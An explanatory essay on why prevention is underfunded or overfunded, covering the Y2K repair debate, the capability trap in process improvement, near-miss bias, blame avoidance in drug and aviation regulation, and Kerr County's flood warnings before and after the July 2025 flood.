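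The fear about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, was mostly mistaken. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. Testing in the last months of 1999 suggested 0.001%. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 billion or more, so the forecast fell from at least 600 million failures to about 300,000. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only about three of those had a fault. Kraft still thought the search was necessary, because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked.

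### Was it worth repairing?

Koskinen believed that without the work of the previous two years, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000. He thought banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed, payrolls would have failed, and telephone and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. This is one man's judgement of what would have happened, and he had run the programme. It is most believable for large financial systems, which use dates constantly. Federal agencies had worked on their systems for about four years, so they could hardly have repaired them all in a week after a failure.

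In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) makes the main opposing case, that most of the money was wasted. He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and brought some side benefits. But he argues that organizations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed everything else only when it broke, a policy called "fix on failure", because they already had ways of coping with unreliable software. He also expected failures to be spread over time, because many financial systems process future dates and many organizations began their 2000 financial year in 1999.

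Quiggin thought the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. He knew of no reported failure in a critical system during 1999, so his best estimate was that there would be none in 2000 either, even if all further repairs stopped.

Even with no critical failures in 1999, the expected number for 2000 could have been well above zero. If failures occur independently, there is a 5% chance of seeing none when three are expected (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), and doubling three gives an expected six critical failures in 2000. The calm of 1999 also followed several years of repairs, although Quiggin points out that some of the organizations that got through it were poorly prepared.

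His best evidence comes from countries that did much less. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The US and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries. Officials had predicted trouble for countries that neglected the work, but no serious disruption followed in any of them. Even the Senate committee, which defended the American spending, found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising".

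Defenders of the repairs reply that other countries depended less on computers. Koskinen explained that many power stations and telephone networks in developing countries still used analogue controls, which had no date to misread. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd when applied to Italy. He adds that, by the usual account of the fault, countries with older computers should have suffered more.

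Italy did make some repairs, though. IDC's figures for 1999, which Thomas quotes, put Y2K spending at $2.5 billion in Italy and $34 billion in the United States. Per telephone line, a rough guide to how many computers each country had, that was about $97 against $195. The real gap was probably wider, since Americans had been spending heavily for longer. But Quiggin says that Italy limited its repairs to critical systems, which is close to the policy he recommends. Italy's experience supports repairing less, but it can't show what would have happened if Italy had repaired nothing.

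Differences between countries also remain after adjusting for the number of computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's adjusted index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, although the Center argued that spending varied much less than critics thought.

Part of the explanation is that countries shared the repairs. When a software company corrected a product, customers everywhere could use the corrected version. Engineers also spent about a year establishing that lifts were safe, and after that nobody else had to check. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and copy the results, as Italy had. That might have been sensible for a small country. But somebody had to test the lifts and write the tools first, and the countries that depended most on computers had the most to lose by waiting. The safety of those who copied the work therefore doesn't show that the original work was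 unnecessary.

Many countries also did more, and did it later, than outsiders realized. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of 1999. Some organizations just set their clocks back, which avoided the fault temporarily. Koskinen told a congressional hearing in January that many countries had been much further along than they reported, according to Computerworld.

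Small American firms are a better test of fix on failure, because they worked in the same country and often did little to prepare. Few reported trouble, but the President's council pointed out that businesses seldom report problems they quickly solve, and that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches by the end of 1999 without the public noticing. Quiggin reasonably concludes that most small firms had successfully fixed their computers on failure.

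The method works when someone notices the failure at once and can tolerate a short interruption. A shopkeeper whose till prints 1900 can write receipts by hand. In the Down's syndrome case nothing seemed broken, so nobody knew anything needed fixing. A failure can also damage equipment before anyone intervenes. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, a control program at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero. It could accept only a positive number, so it shut the plant down, damaging equipment and delaying production. Staff at a sister plant were warned in time and switched to manual control.

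On this evidence, it was worth repairing the large systems that handled money, medical results and dangerous equipment, but much less worthwhile to check every small office. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Koskinen granted that many smaller organizations had managed with last-minute repairs, and Quiggin wanted a vigorous effort for critical systems. They differ mostly over how many systems were critical and how confidently anyone could have known that beforehand.

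### How much was wasted?

In January 2000 IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* breaks this down into $40–50 billion on repairs, $19.9 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra staff over the new year. IDC's John Gantz called the excess on repairs a "hype tax". The overspending was about 22% of IDC's own worldwide total of $320 billion, so even this estimate implies that nearly four-fifths of the money was justified.

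Estimates of how much of the Y2K money was well spent vary widely. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on Y2K committees, told Slate in 2009 that 80–90% was. Robert Glass, in *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* (Communications of the ACM), suspected it was 99%. Quiggin thinks it was less than half. All three estimates are opinions that don't rest on an agreed method.

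The Y2K repair work could have been necessary even if some of the money was wasted. Thomas says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, and made their customers buy new models. Contingency plans are harder to judge. An unused plan can still be worth having, like fire insurance in a year without a fire, though a company can pay too much for either.

A proper evaluation might have narrowed the range. Australia's programme had an estimated national cost of 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The American council's final report was about 30 pages plus appendices. The Senate committee declared the spending justified because of what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't show what the money achieved. Quiggin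 suggests that when everyone has supported a policy, nobody has much interest in finding out afterwards that it cost too much.

### The backlash

In his *Rankin On Thursday* column of 6 January 2000, the New Zealand economist Keith Rankin (2000) was already answering people who said consultants had invented the bug. Inside companies, executives who had approved the spending wanted to know why it had been necessary. A partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers told Computerworld that a client had phoned him in a panic on the way to a meeting, expecting to be asked whether the spending had been "overkill". Another manager, who had been reprimanded 18 months earlier for calling the work excessive, could now tell his colleagues that he had been right.

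On 27 January two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives held a hearing subtitled "did the world overreact, and what did we learn?" A snowstorm had just closed most of the government in Washington for two days. Congresswoman Constance Morella asked how the storm could have caused more damage and inconvenience than Y2K.

U.S. officials had not predicted a catastrophe at home. In late 1999 Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", as CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported, and Brown and Campbell forecast only a brief effect on economic growth. These forecasts took the repairs into account, and events in the United States matched them. But the public had also heard from survivalists and excitable pundits, and anyone who remembers only their warnings will see the uneventful night as a failed prediction. This is part of why the repairs were later called a waste. It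 is an example of the preparedness paradox, although officials had in fact been wrong about Italy.

The organizations best placed to explain the result soon closed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the international centre planned to close on 1 March. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) records that the President's council shut at the end of March. "Like a lot of things in government, if it works well nobody cares much," Koskinen told Winter.

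Historians and journalists later disputed the view that the repairs had been a waste. Slate's retrospective described the work as a rare case of a country spending heavily before a disaster. Twenty years after the event, the historian Zachary Loeb wrote in Newsday that people remembered Y2K as a joke or a hoax because the repairs had succeeded. Five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that almost nobody on either side had changed their mind.

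Even the common belief that the public considers Y2K a hoax is based on impressions. David Eddy, the programmer usually credited with the name "Y2K", told Winter he would bet that most outsiders thought it was a hoax, and that he would love to run a poll.

### Did the episode change anything later?

Thomas says people now cite Y2K to dismiss expert warnings, for instance about climate change. An article in The Conversation makes the same complaint about climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination. Quiggin, who thinks the Y2K sceptics were right, also recalls in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the repairs, then adopted Y2K as a favourite example as soon as the date had passed safely.

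These anecdotes about arguments people make don't show that Y2K lowered trust in experts, since someone who already rejects climate science will use any convenient example. The economist Michael Mandel worried that the public would ignore the next warning, but this was a prediction, unsupported by any measurement of later budgets or attitudes.

The effects on business are easier to see. Companies compiled lists of their computer systems, often for the first time, and heads of computing gained influence in boardrooms. American firms hired Indian programmers to help with the repairs. According to Slate, the economists Devashish Mitra and Priya Ranjan found that this outsourcing kept growing after the repairs were finished.

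The next well-known date fault falls in 2038. Many Unix systems counted time in seconds from the start of 1970 and stored the count in 32 binary digits. One digit normally marks whether the number is negative, so the count can go no higher than 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion seconds, a limit it will reach in January 2038. The Senate committee expected that programmers would be less likely to overlook another date problem after Y2K. The Conversation expects most of the affected systems to be gone by then. Neither offers data on whether Y2K has made organizations prepare earlier or made their managers less willing to pay. Systems repaired by windowing have smaller deadlines, and Thomas said in 2017 that no one knew how many of these systems remained.

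### Why did anyone pay for it?

Up to mid-1995, Y2K looks like an ordinary case of neglected prevention, with hardly anyone acting on the problem. The computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to warn people in 1971, when using four-digit years in new programs would have avoided much of the later work. In a British survey of 535 organizations in May 1995, 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were, and 8% of the organizations had carried out a full audit.

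Unlike a flood, the Y2K problem had a known date, and it was close. An executive who ignored the problem in 1997 would probably still be working when it arrived and have to answer for the consequences.

Managers could also see the failure before it happened. At Chrysler, they only had to change the clock to learn what an unrepaired plant would do. Few kinds of prevention let people see so directly what would happen without them. A company that repaired its payroll system also kept most of the benefit, a working payroll system, though its suppliers and customers gained too.

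Auditors raised Y2K with company boards. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had told clients to obtain assurances that their essential systems would work. Without those assurances, the auditors might be unable to approve the accounts on the assumption that the business would continue. American regulators reminded public companies that anti-fraud rules covered their disclosures about Y2K, and Visa prepared to fine banks whose systems could not handle the new cards. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1997) reports that US federal auditors had put the problem on their list of high-risk issues by February 1997.

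Companies also feared lawsuits. Jurors could easily understand the fault and knew it could be repaired, so a firm that had knowingly left it alone would have had a poor defence. Congress reduced this threat a little with a 1998 law protecting companies that shared Y2K information in good faith and a 1999 law discouraging frivolous claims.

Quiggin thinks these pressures worked too well. He explains this as a form of blame avoidance, which means choosing the action least likely to attract blame even when another would do more good. To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose a complete repair costs a firm $10 million and removes all risk, while repairing only the critical systems costs $1 million and leaves a 5% chance of a failure that would cost $50 million.

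- The complete repair costs $10 million.
- The limited repair costs $1 million plus an expected loss of 0.05 × $50 million, or $3.5 million altogether.

The limited repair is better for the firm but may not be better for its computing manager, who gets little credit for the saving and could lose his job if the system fails. If he orders the complete repair and nothing happens, he can say that it worked. Koskinen, who was on the other side of the argument, described the same pressure. He said that after a major failure, no executive could have defended himself by saying "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

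This also helps explain why the most expensive programmes were concentrated in English-speaking countries. Ideas and newspaper stories spread quickly between them, and Quiggin argues that their legal systems relied more on lawsuits to assign blame. He suggests appointing official sceptics to argue against a consensus and evaluating such programmes properly afterwards. He doubts that either measure would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thinks they might have reduced it and moved more money into general disaster preparedness.

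## Why do organizations reward solving crises more than preventing them?

Executives paid for Y2K repairs partly because they knew when the failure would come and expected to be blamed for it. A factory manager doesn't know when the next machine will break down, but a factory should still be one of the easier places to fund prevention. The company that pays for maintenance keeps most of the benefit and bears most of the cost of its own breakdowns, so it doesn't depend on voters' gratitude or neighbours' generosity.

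Repenning and Sterman (2001) argue in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* that companies often neglect process improvement, which includes maintenance, training and the search for the causes of defects. The two MIT researchers drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications. Their title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

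### Working harder and working smarter

In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the process's capability, which is the usable output per hour. Improvement work slowly builds capability, but it declines as machines wear and procedures become outdated.

Managers compare output with a target, and output usually falls short because targets keep rising. They can respond by making people work harder, through overtime, shorter breaks or closer supervision. A 20% longer week might produce 20% more, but only while the overtime lasts. Or they can have people "work smarter" by improving the process, which makes every later hour more productive. Improvement takes months for a simple machine and years for a complex process like product development, and it sometimes fails. Meanwhile, machines stand idle for maintenance and staff are away for training, so results get worse before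 they get better.

Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can find more time for production only by skipping maintenance and training. This works at first because a machine that misses one service keeps running. Later it breaks down more often, output falls short again, managers apply more pressure, and people skip more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap. The same feedback can also help a company, since fewer breakdowns leave mechanics more time for maintenance, which reduces breakdowns further.

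### An illustration over twelve months

The figures here are invented. A team works 40 hours a week, 30 on production and 10 on improvement. Its capability is 10 units an hour, so it makes 300 units a week. Capability falls by 10% a month, and each weekly hour of improvement adds back 0.1:

weekly output = hours of production × capability

next month's capability = 0.9 × this month's capability + 0.1 × weekly hours of improvement

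When the team spends 10 hours on improvement, it gains and loses one unit of capability each month, so output stays at 300. Then head office sets a target of 350. The table shows weekly output under three responses to the target.

| Month | Cut improvement to 5 hours | Cut improvement as far as the target requires | Raise improvement to 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 250 |
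| 2 | 333 | 350 | 263 |
| 3 | 317 | 350 | 274 |
| 4 | 303 | 321 | 284 |
| 5 | 290 | 289 | 293 |
| 6 | 278 | 260 | 301 |
| 12 | 230 | 138 | 336 |

Cutting improvement work to five hours raises output by a sixth in the first month. Output drops below 300 in month five, but the team's total output since the change stays above the old plan's total until month eight. If the team never restores the lost hours, output eventually settles at 175.

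A manager who insists on 350 units falls into the capability trap. She meets the target for three months by cutting improvement time to five hours, then about three, then half an hour. By month four she has almost no improvement time left to cut, and even 40 hours of production yields only 321 units.

Raising improvement time to 15 hours immediately cuts output by a sixth. Output passes 300 units a week in month six and eventually reaches 375, but the team doesn't make up its lost production until month twelve. A manager who changes jobs after nine months therefore has a record of lower total production, and her successor gets the gains.

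### Why managers blame the workers

Repenning and Sterman think managers often learn the wrong lesson from experience, because they have to guess why output is low, and people tend to look for causes close at hand. An operator stands next to the defective part, while the poor maintenance that caused the defect may have happened months earlier, so managers may blame the operator. Psychologists call this habit of blaming a person's character instead of the situation the fundamental attribution error.

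Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. She assumes the staff are slacking, so she pressures them. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the rise in output, so she concludes that each worker had six hours of slack, three times the true figure, and that pressure works. When the skipped training and improvement work later reduce capability, she thinks the staff are slacking again.

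Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. Workers make it worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid faults, hoping someone else's would be found first. One project manager recalled that his boss made him call every hour until a faulty prototype worked. The team soon fixed it, which seemed to prove the boss right, but they had already been working around the clock, and the calls took up some of their time.

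Companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the people who carry them out. One project leader told researchers that he had risen this way. People promoted this way tend to favour others like themselves, so a company can end up with senior managers who have seldom seen prevention rewarded.

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) gives other reasons why companies favour repairing defects over preventing them. Defective parts pile up on the factory floor, while the fault that produces them stays hidden inside a machine. Most accounting systems record the money already spent on a defective part, but not the value of preventing one. Invisibility is only part of the explanation, because working harder and repairing defects also bring quicker and more certain results than prevention.

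### Two programmes at one car maker

The 2002 paper compares two improvement programmes in a division of an American car maker that designed and made electronic components. It is based on 64 interviews with 56 people, along with company records and observation. The same executive led both programmes.

The manufacturing programme aimed to move parts through the plants faster. At the start, one product took 18 days to make, but people did useful work on it for only about two hours, or 0.5% of that time. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut its average production time from about 15 days to less than one. It then had enough spare floor space to do without two of five planned factories, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

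The executive then took charge of product development and asked for 50% more throughput in two years. Engineers had to learn new software and document their designs for a shared library while meeting their usual deadlines. Most skipped the documentation, so the library had little to reuse. None of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their work, and they blamed a lack of time. Managers blamed a lack of discipline, and the one in charge of the programme suggested that Western engineers were less disciplined than Japanese and German ones.

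Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes mainly to the delay before results appeared. Parts never took more than a month to get through a plant, so the executive had to stay committed for only a few months before seeing results. Development projects took more than three years. This explanation is plausible, but the programmes also differed in other ways. For example, the first development teams had computers too weak to run the new software.

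The paper can't show how common the capability trap is, because the researchers deliberately chose one dramatic success and one failure. They acknowledge that they can generalize only so far from two programmes in a single company, and that hindsight can distort people's memories. Their 2001 article makes a broader claim, that the same dynamics appeared in almost every organization they had studied. It also cites a finding that fewer than 10% of America's thousand largest companies had well-developed programmes of Total Quality Management, an improvement method that had worked well for companies that used it seriously. This shows that companies neglect a useful method, but they could have many reasons.

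The theory makes testable predictions. The trap should be more likely where improvement takes longer to produce results, where more other things change in the meantime, and where people and machines have less spare time.

### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

Du Pont, the chemicals company, found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran for 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy with breakdowns to do the planned maintenance that would have prevented them. A team at the company built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game. Players who cut maintenance did well at first and then watched their plant decline, while those who increased it saw costs rise before they fell. About 1,200 people had taken part in workshops using the game by the end of 1992.

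| | Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 | 23 comparable plants that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in time between pump failures, per doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in maintenance costs | −20% | +7% |

The comparison group makes this better evidence than a single success story, although the plants that adopted the programme may have been better run to begin with. A member of the team predicted that the company would take people away as soon as breakdowns fell, and that the problems would then return. Corporate cost-cutting did reduce staff and stop the programme from growing. But the cuts covered the whole company, so they don't prove that executives had wrongly concluded that a plant with few breakdowns needed less maintenance.

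British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, an increase that managers had learned to expect from playing the game. In 1996 the company announced that it would close the refinery. Staff who stayed continued the programme, and in 1998 another firm agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million and keep it open. Annual pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Some of that fall may have come before the programme began, and the threat of closure probably made the remaining staff try harder.

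Impatience alone is a poor explanation for why a team at the Lima refinery took so long to make one repair. Members of the team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane. When they finally did it, the work took two weeks and cost $5,000. It saved $1.5 million a year, so it paid for itself in little more than a day of operation, and even a manager who cared only about the current quarter should have approved it. Repenning and Sterman conclude that the team hadn't acted sooner because its members believed they had no time for improvements and could not make a difference.

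### Why does neglect only occasionally end in disaster?

Many companies cut maintenance and training without collapsing. In one survey, 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Most large accounting studies find that companies that make this trade, or that meet analysts' forecasts, perform better afterwards. Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) try to explain this finding in *Making the Numbers?*, using a simulated company that divides its effort between current revenue and capability.

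A temporary cut is sometimes harmless. Suppose the invented team from the table moves five hours from improvement to production for one month, then restores them.

- If it normally spends 10 hours on improvement, it gains 50 units of weekly output in that month. Capability then takes a long time to recover, and the later monthly losses add up to 150.
- If it normally spends 20 hours on improvement, which gives the highest long-run output in this example, it gains 100 and later loses 100.

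A team that already invests enough in its capability can cut that investment to raise output for a while and lose almost nothing later. A team investing too little that does the same eventually loses three times the output it gained, but the largest monthly loss is only 5% of its output, which is easy to miss or to blame on something else.

In the simulation, a company that reacts strongly to missed targets has a tipping point. It can cut investment during a bad year and recover as long as its capability stays above that point. If capability falls below it, the company misses targets and makes further cuts, which lower capability even more. In one test, the company recovered after a 25% shock to revenue but collapsed after a 30% shock. Companies that gave enough weight to restoring their capability had no tipping point and never collapsed.

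A manager can't easily find the tipping point. She may cut training in one downturn and maintenance in the next, and earn praise both times for her financial discipline. Each success encourages her to cut more next time. Looking at other companies can mislead her too. Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of management style and market volatility. In volatile markets, most of the companies that strongly favoured short-term revenue failed. The survivors had steady revenue and above-average returns, largely because they had been lucky, so they looked like good examples to follow.

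The simulation shows that the praise for meeting targets and the warnings about neglect could both be justified. It can't show how many real companies are near a tipping point, which Rahmandad and colleagues leave to later research. They mention some real disasters that critics have blamed on short-term thinking, including the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery.

Managers can also exhaust an organization without facing a crisis. In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software organizations whose capabilities diverged despite similar technology and circumstances. In their simulation of how this happens, managers look for the best workload by adjusting it gradually. Adding work seems to succeed because its full harm appears later, so managers add too much and capability declines. Rahmandad and Repenning call this the adaptation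 trap. Rahmandad's earlier paper, *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, describes one source of the delay, the staff time that products continue to need after release. The contrast between the two organizations shows that decline isn't inevitable.

Cuts in long-term spending do not always harm a company's owners. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* argues that short-term pressure disciplines managers and raises a firm's value, even though it reduces research and development. Society bears most of the loss, because other firms can learn from research they did not pay for.

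### Credit for a lucky escape

The evidence suggests that people often treat a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as a success. A manager might therefore overlook a sign that she has cut too much.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some participants learned that the manager's mission had succeeded, others that it had failed, and others that luck had narrowly prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both significantly better than the one who failed. An organization that judges people this way gives them little reason to fix a fault that might never cause an accident. Fixing it takes time and money, while leaving it alone harms a manager's reputation only if it causes a failure.

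In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures but told only one group about near misses. The people who knew about the near misses felt safer and were more willing to choose the riskier option.

Feeling a little safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think a faulty part fails on either 10% or 50% of flights, and consider the two rates equally likely, so their average estimate is 30%. After one flight without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, and their average estimate falls to about 24%. But if they already know from long records that the part fails on 30% of flights, one flight without a failure shouldn't change their estimate. And if they hadn't known about the fault at all, discovering it should make them more worried.

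How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to later risks. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied situations such as an approaching hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. They counted only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, excluding last-minute rescues. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

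The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, in *Interpreting Near Misses*, notes that most people find near misses reassuring, whereas safety professionals treat them as warnings. He thinks hindsight explains part of the difference, because experts and journalists search for earlier signs of trouble after every serious accident. They have less reason to search when no accident occurs, so safety professionals may think near misses predict accidents better than they do.

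Research on pilots supports the broader finding that people judge decisions by their results, though it doesn't repeat the NASA experiments. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports a test of this tendency in 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. Another PsyPost article, *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes research suggesting that when pilots who fly by sight stray into cloud, a safe landing can lead them to think better of a bad decision.

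Leaders may be able to reduce the problem. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a later study of NASA, which found that people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency and when the project's importance was made clear. But recognizing a near miss doesn't remove its cause, and the engineers who could do that may already be busy with the latest breakdown.

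## When does prevention get funded although its results are hard to see?

Governments sometimes spend heavily to prevent harms that never happen. Within weeks of one soldier's death from swine flu, President Ford set out to vaccinate the United States. He had reason to fear blame if an epidemic came, even though he couldn't count on gratitude for preventing one. Managers who paid for Y2K repairs were in a similar position, and they paid partly because they expected to answer for any failure.

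R. Kent Weaver gave the standard account of this motive in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians will often give up some credit to avoid blame. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorted the methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. Officials can change how a decision looks, arrange for someone else to be responsible for it, or choose the policy that is hardest to criticize.

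Fear of blame can produce too little prevention or too much, depending largely on which harms the public can trace to a decision. Nobody gets much blame for a missing levee while the river is low. But an official who must personally sign an approval can be blamed if what they approved causes harm, so they may demand more precautions than the risk justifies.

### Deaths from a drug and deaths from delay

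If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified and can hire lawyers, and her signature is on the approval. If she delays a good drug for a year, people die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that the drug could have saved them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug would save 1,000 lives in the coming year if it is sound, but would kill 2,000 people if it has a hidden fault. Another year of trials would reveal the fault. If p is the chance of a fault, approving the drug now saves more lives than waiting when

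(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 2,000,

which is true whenever p is below one in three. Now suppose the regulator gives a death from delay only a tenth of the weight of a death from the drug, because nobody will blame her for it. She then approves only when

(1 − p) × 100 > p × 2,000,

so p has to be below about 4.8%. At a 5% risk she orders another year of trials, at an expected cost of 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 850 lives. Drug review is itself a form of prevention, and here the public gets too much of it, because the harm done by the precaution is the harm nobody sees.

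Alexander Schmidt, head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described this pressure in 1974. He said Congress had held countless hearings to criticize the agency for approving drugs, but he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress had required companies to prove that new drugs worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year then fell by more than half. Other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds, may explain part of the decline.

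The pressure on the FDA changed when the people harmed by slow drug reviews became visible. AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters in October 1988, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Officials may hurry reviews because deadlines expose them to blame for missing them.

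### Preventing the last disaster

After the attacks of September 2001, no American politician wanted to be responsible for another hijacking. The government strengthened cockpit doors and greatly expanded the force of armed marshals on flights. In *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures*, Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated that each life saved cost about $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals. Both figures depend on guesses about how many attacks each measure would stop, but the second is more than 200 times the first, so the guesses could be far off without changing which measure costs less per life saved. An official who cut the marshals would be blamed for the next hijacking whether or not a marshal could have stopped it.

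Disasters also give people who already wanted prevention a chance to get it funded. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which the public and officials learn about at the same time. By his account, officials can't keep such an event off the agenda, but prevention gets funded only if somebody is ready to ask for it. After American earthquakes, an organized group of scientists and engineers pressed Congress to reduce future damage. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

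### Kerr County before the flood

Kerr County is in a part of Texas known as Flash Flood Alley for its long record of sudden floods. Its officials discussed a better warning system for about a decade before July 2025. In 2016, an engineering study recommended that the county, which had 20 monitors, add dozens more at low-water crossings, according to Click2Houston's *Years of plans, yet Kerr County did not move forward* (2025). One grant application to FEMA was for $731,413 towards a $976,000 system of gauges, high-water detectors and possibly sirens (Texas Tribune, 2025).

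Some of the opposition was local. Good Morning America quotes minutes from 2016 in which one commissioner dreaded sirens going off at night and another, voting against a grant application, called the project "a little extravagant for Kerr County". The commissioners compromised on sensors without sirens, according to WABE's *A decade of missed opportunities*, and the city of Kerrville declined to join an application that would have cost it $50,000.

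The county then failed to get money from outside:

- The state rejected its 2016 application, partly because the county had no current hazard mitigation plan, a state spokesman said in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). More than 100 Texas counties still had no such plan in 2024, by Texas Tribune's count.
- The county applied again in 2017. That August Hurricane Harvey struck, and the state gave the money to counties covered by the disaster declaration, which Kerr was not, according to KSAT (2025).
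- A state flood fund later offered the local river authority a $50,000 grant for a $1 million system and a 30-year loan for the rest. Local officials weren't sure they could repay it, as Texas Tribune (2025) reports.

Invisible benefits explain only part of this record. Everyone involved knew that the river flooded. The commissioners objected to the noise and the price, and the state had more requests than money. Public records obtained for Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* (2025) indicate that the county wasn't a top priority. Each body could also blame another, which is what Hood's second method achieves, even if nobody here planned it. The Harvey decision shows that focusing events can work against prevention. A disaster in one part of Texas led the state to direct its prevention money to the places that had just flooded instead of a county that would flood later.

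### Kerr County afterwards

On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River flooded and killed 119 people, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Flood warning siren testing underway along Guadalupe River in Kerr County* (2026). Within a day, two leading state politicians called for sirens. CBS News' *A year after catastrophic floods, Texas expands warning sirens* reports that the legislature set aside $50 million for them, and that by the following June Kerr County had eight, which cost $716,000. Before the flood, the county had tried for most of a decade to raise about that amount, without success.

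Birkland's work would lead one to expect this pattern, including its limits. Only 30 of the state's 254 counties can apply for the siren money. The legislature chose them because the 2025 floods had hit that area, although the law's author, Senator Paul Bettencourt, told CBS News that the state had to start somewhere.

The parts of the system that people can't see have also lagged behind. In late June 2026 the head of the county's emergency management office called the rules for sounding the sirens a "work in progress", according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026). Only nine gauges measured the river's level across the county, with just one on each of the two upper forks, which together run more than 40 miles. One resident who had lived through the flood told CBS News that nobody could have heard a siren in that storm, and that the county needed linked sensors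 sending alerts to phones and radios. Sirens on 50-foot poles are more visible than river-level data, but they may also be quicker to install than sensors, so the order of work doesn't prove that politicians preferred what voters could see.

The county flooded again in July 2026. At least two people died across the region, compared with more than 130 the year before, according to FOX 7 Austin's *FEMA refuses assistance to Texans hit by Hill Country flooding*. It is hard to tell how much the sirens contributed to this drop, because the storms were different and people who remembered the first would probably have moved to higher ground sooner in the second even without sirens.

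### A rule that ties prevention to relief

The federal money Kerr County sought came from a programme that pays for prevention in places where a disaster has already happened. In 2018 Congress created another source through the Disaster Recovery Reform Act. For each major disaster, the president can set aside an amount equal to 6% of the estimated spending on the main kinds of post-disaster grant, and use it for prevention anywhere in the country. If the government expects to spend $10 billion on those grants, it can put $600 million into prevention. This helps prevention because its funding grows along with relief, which has more political support.

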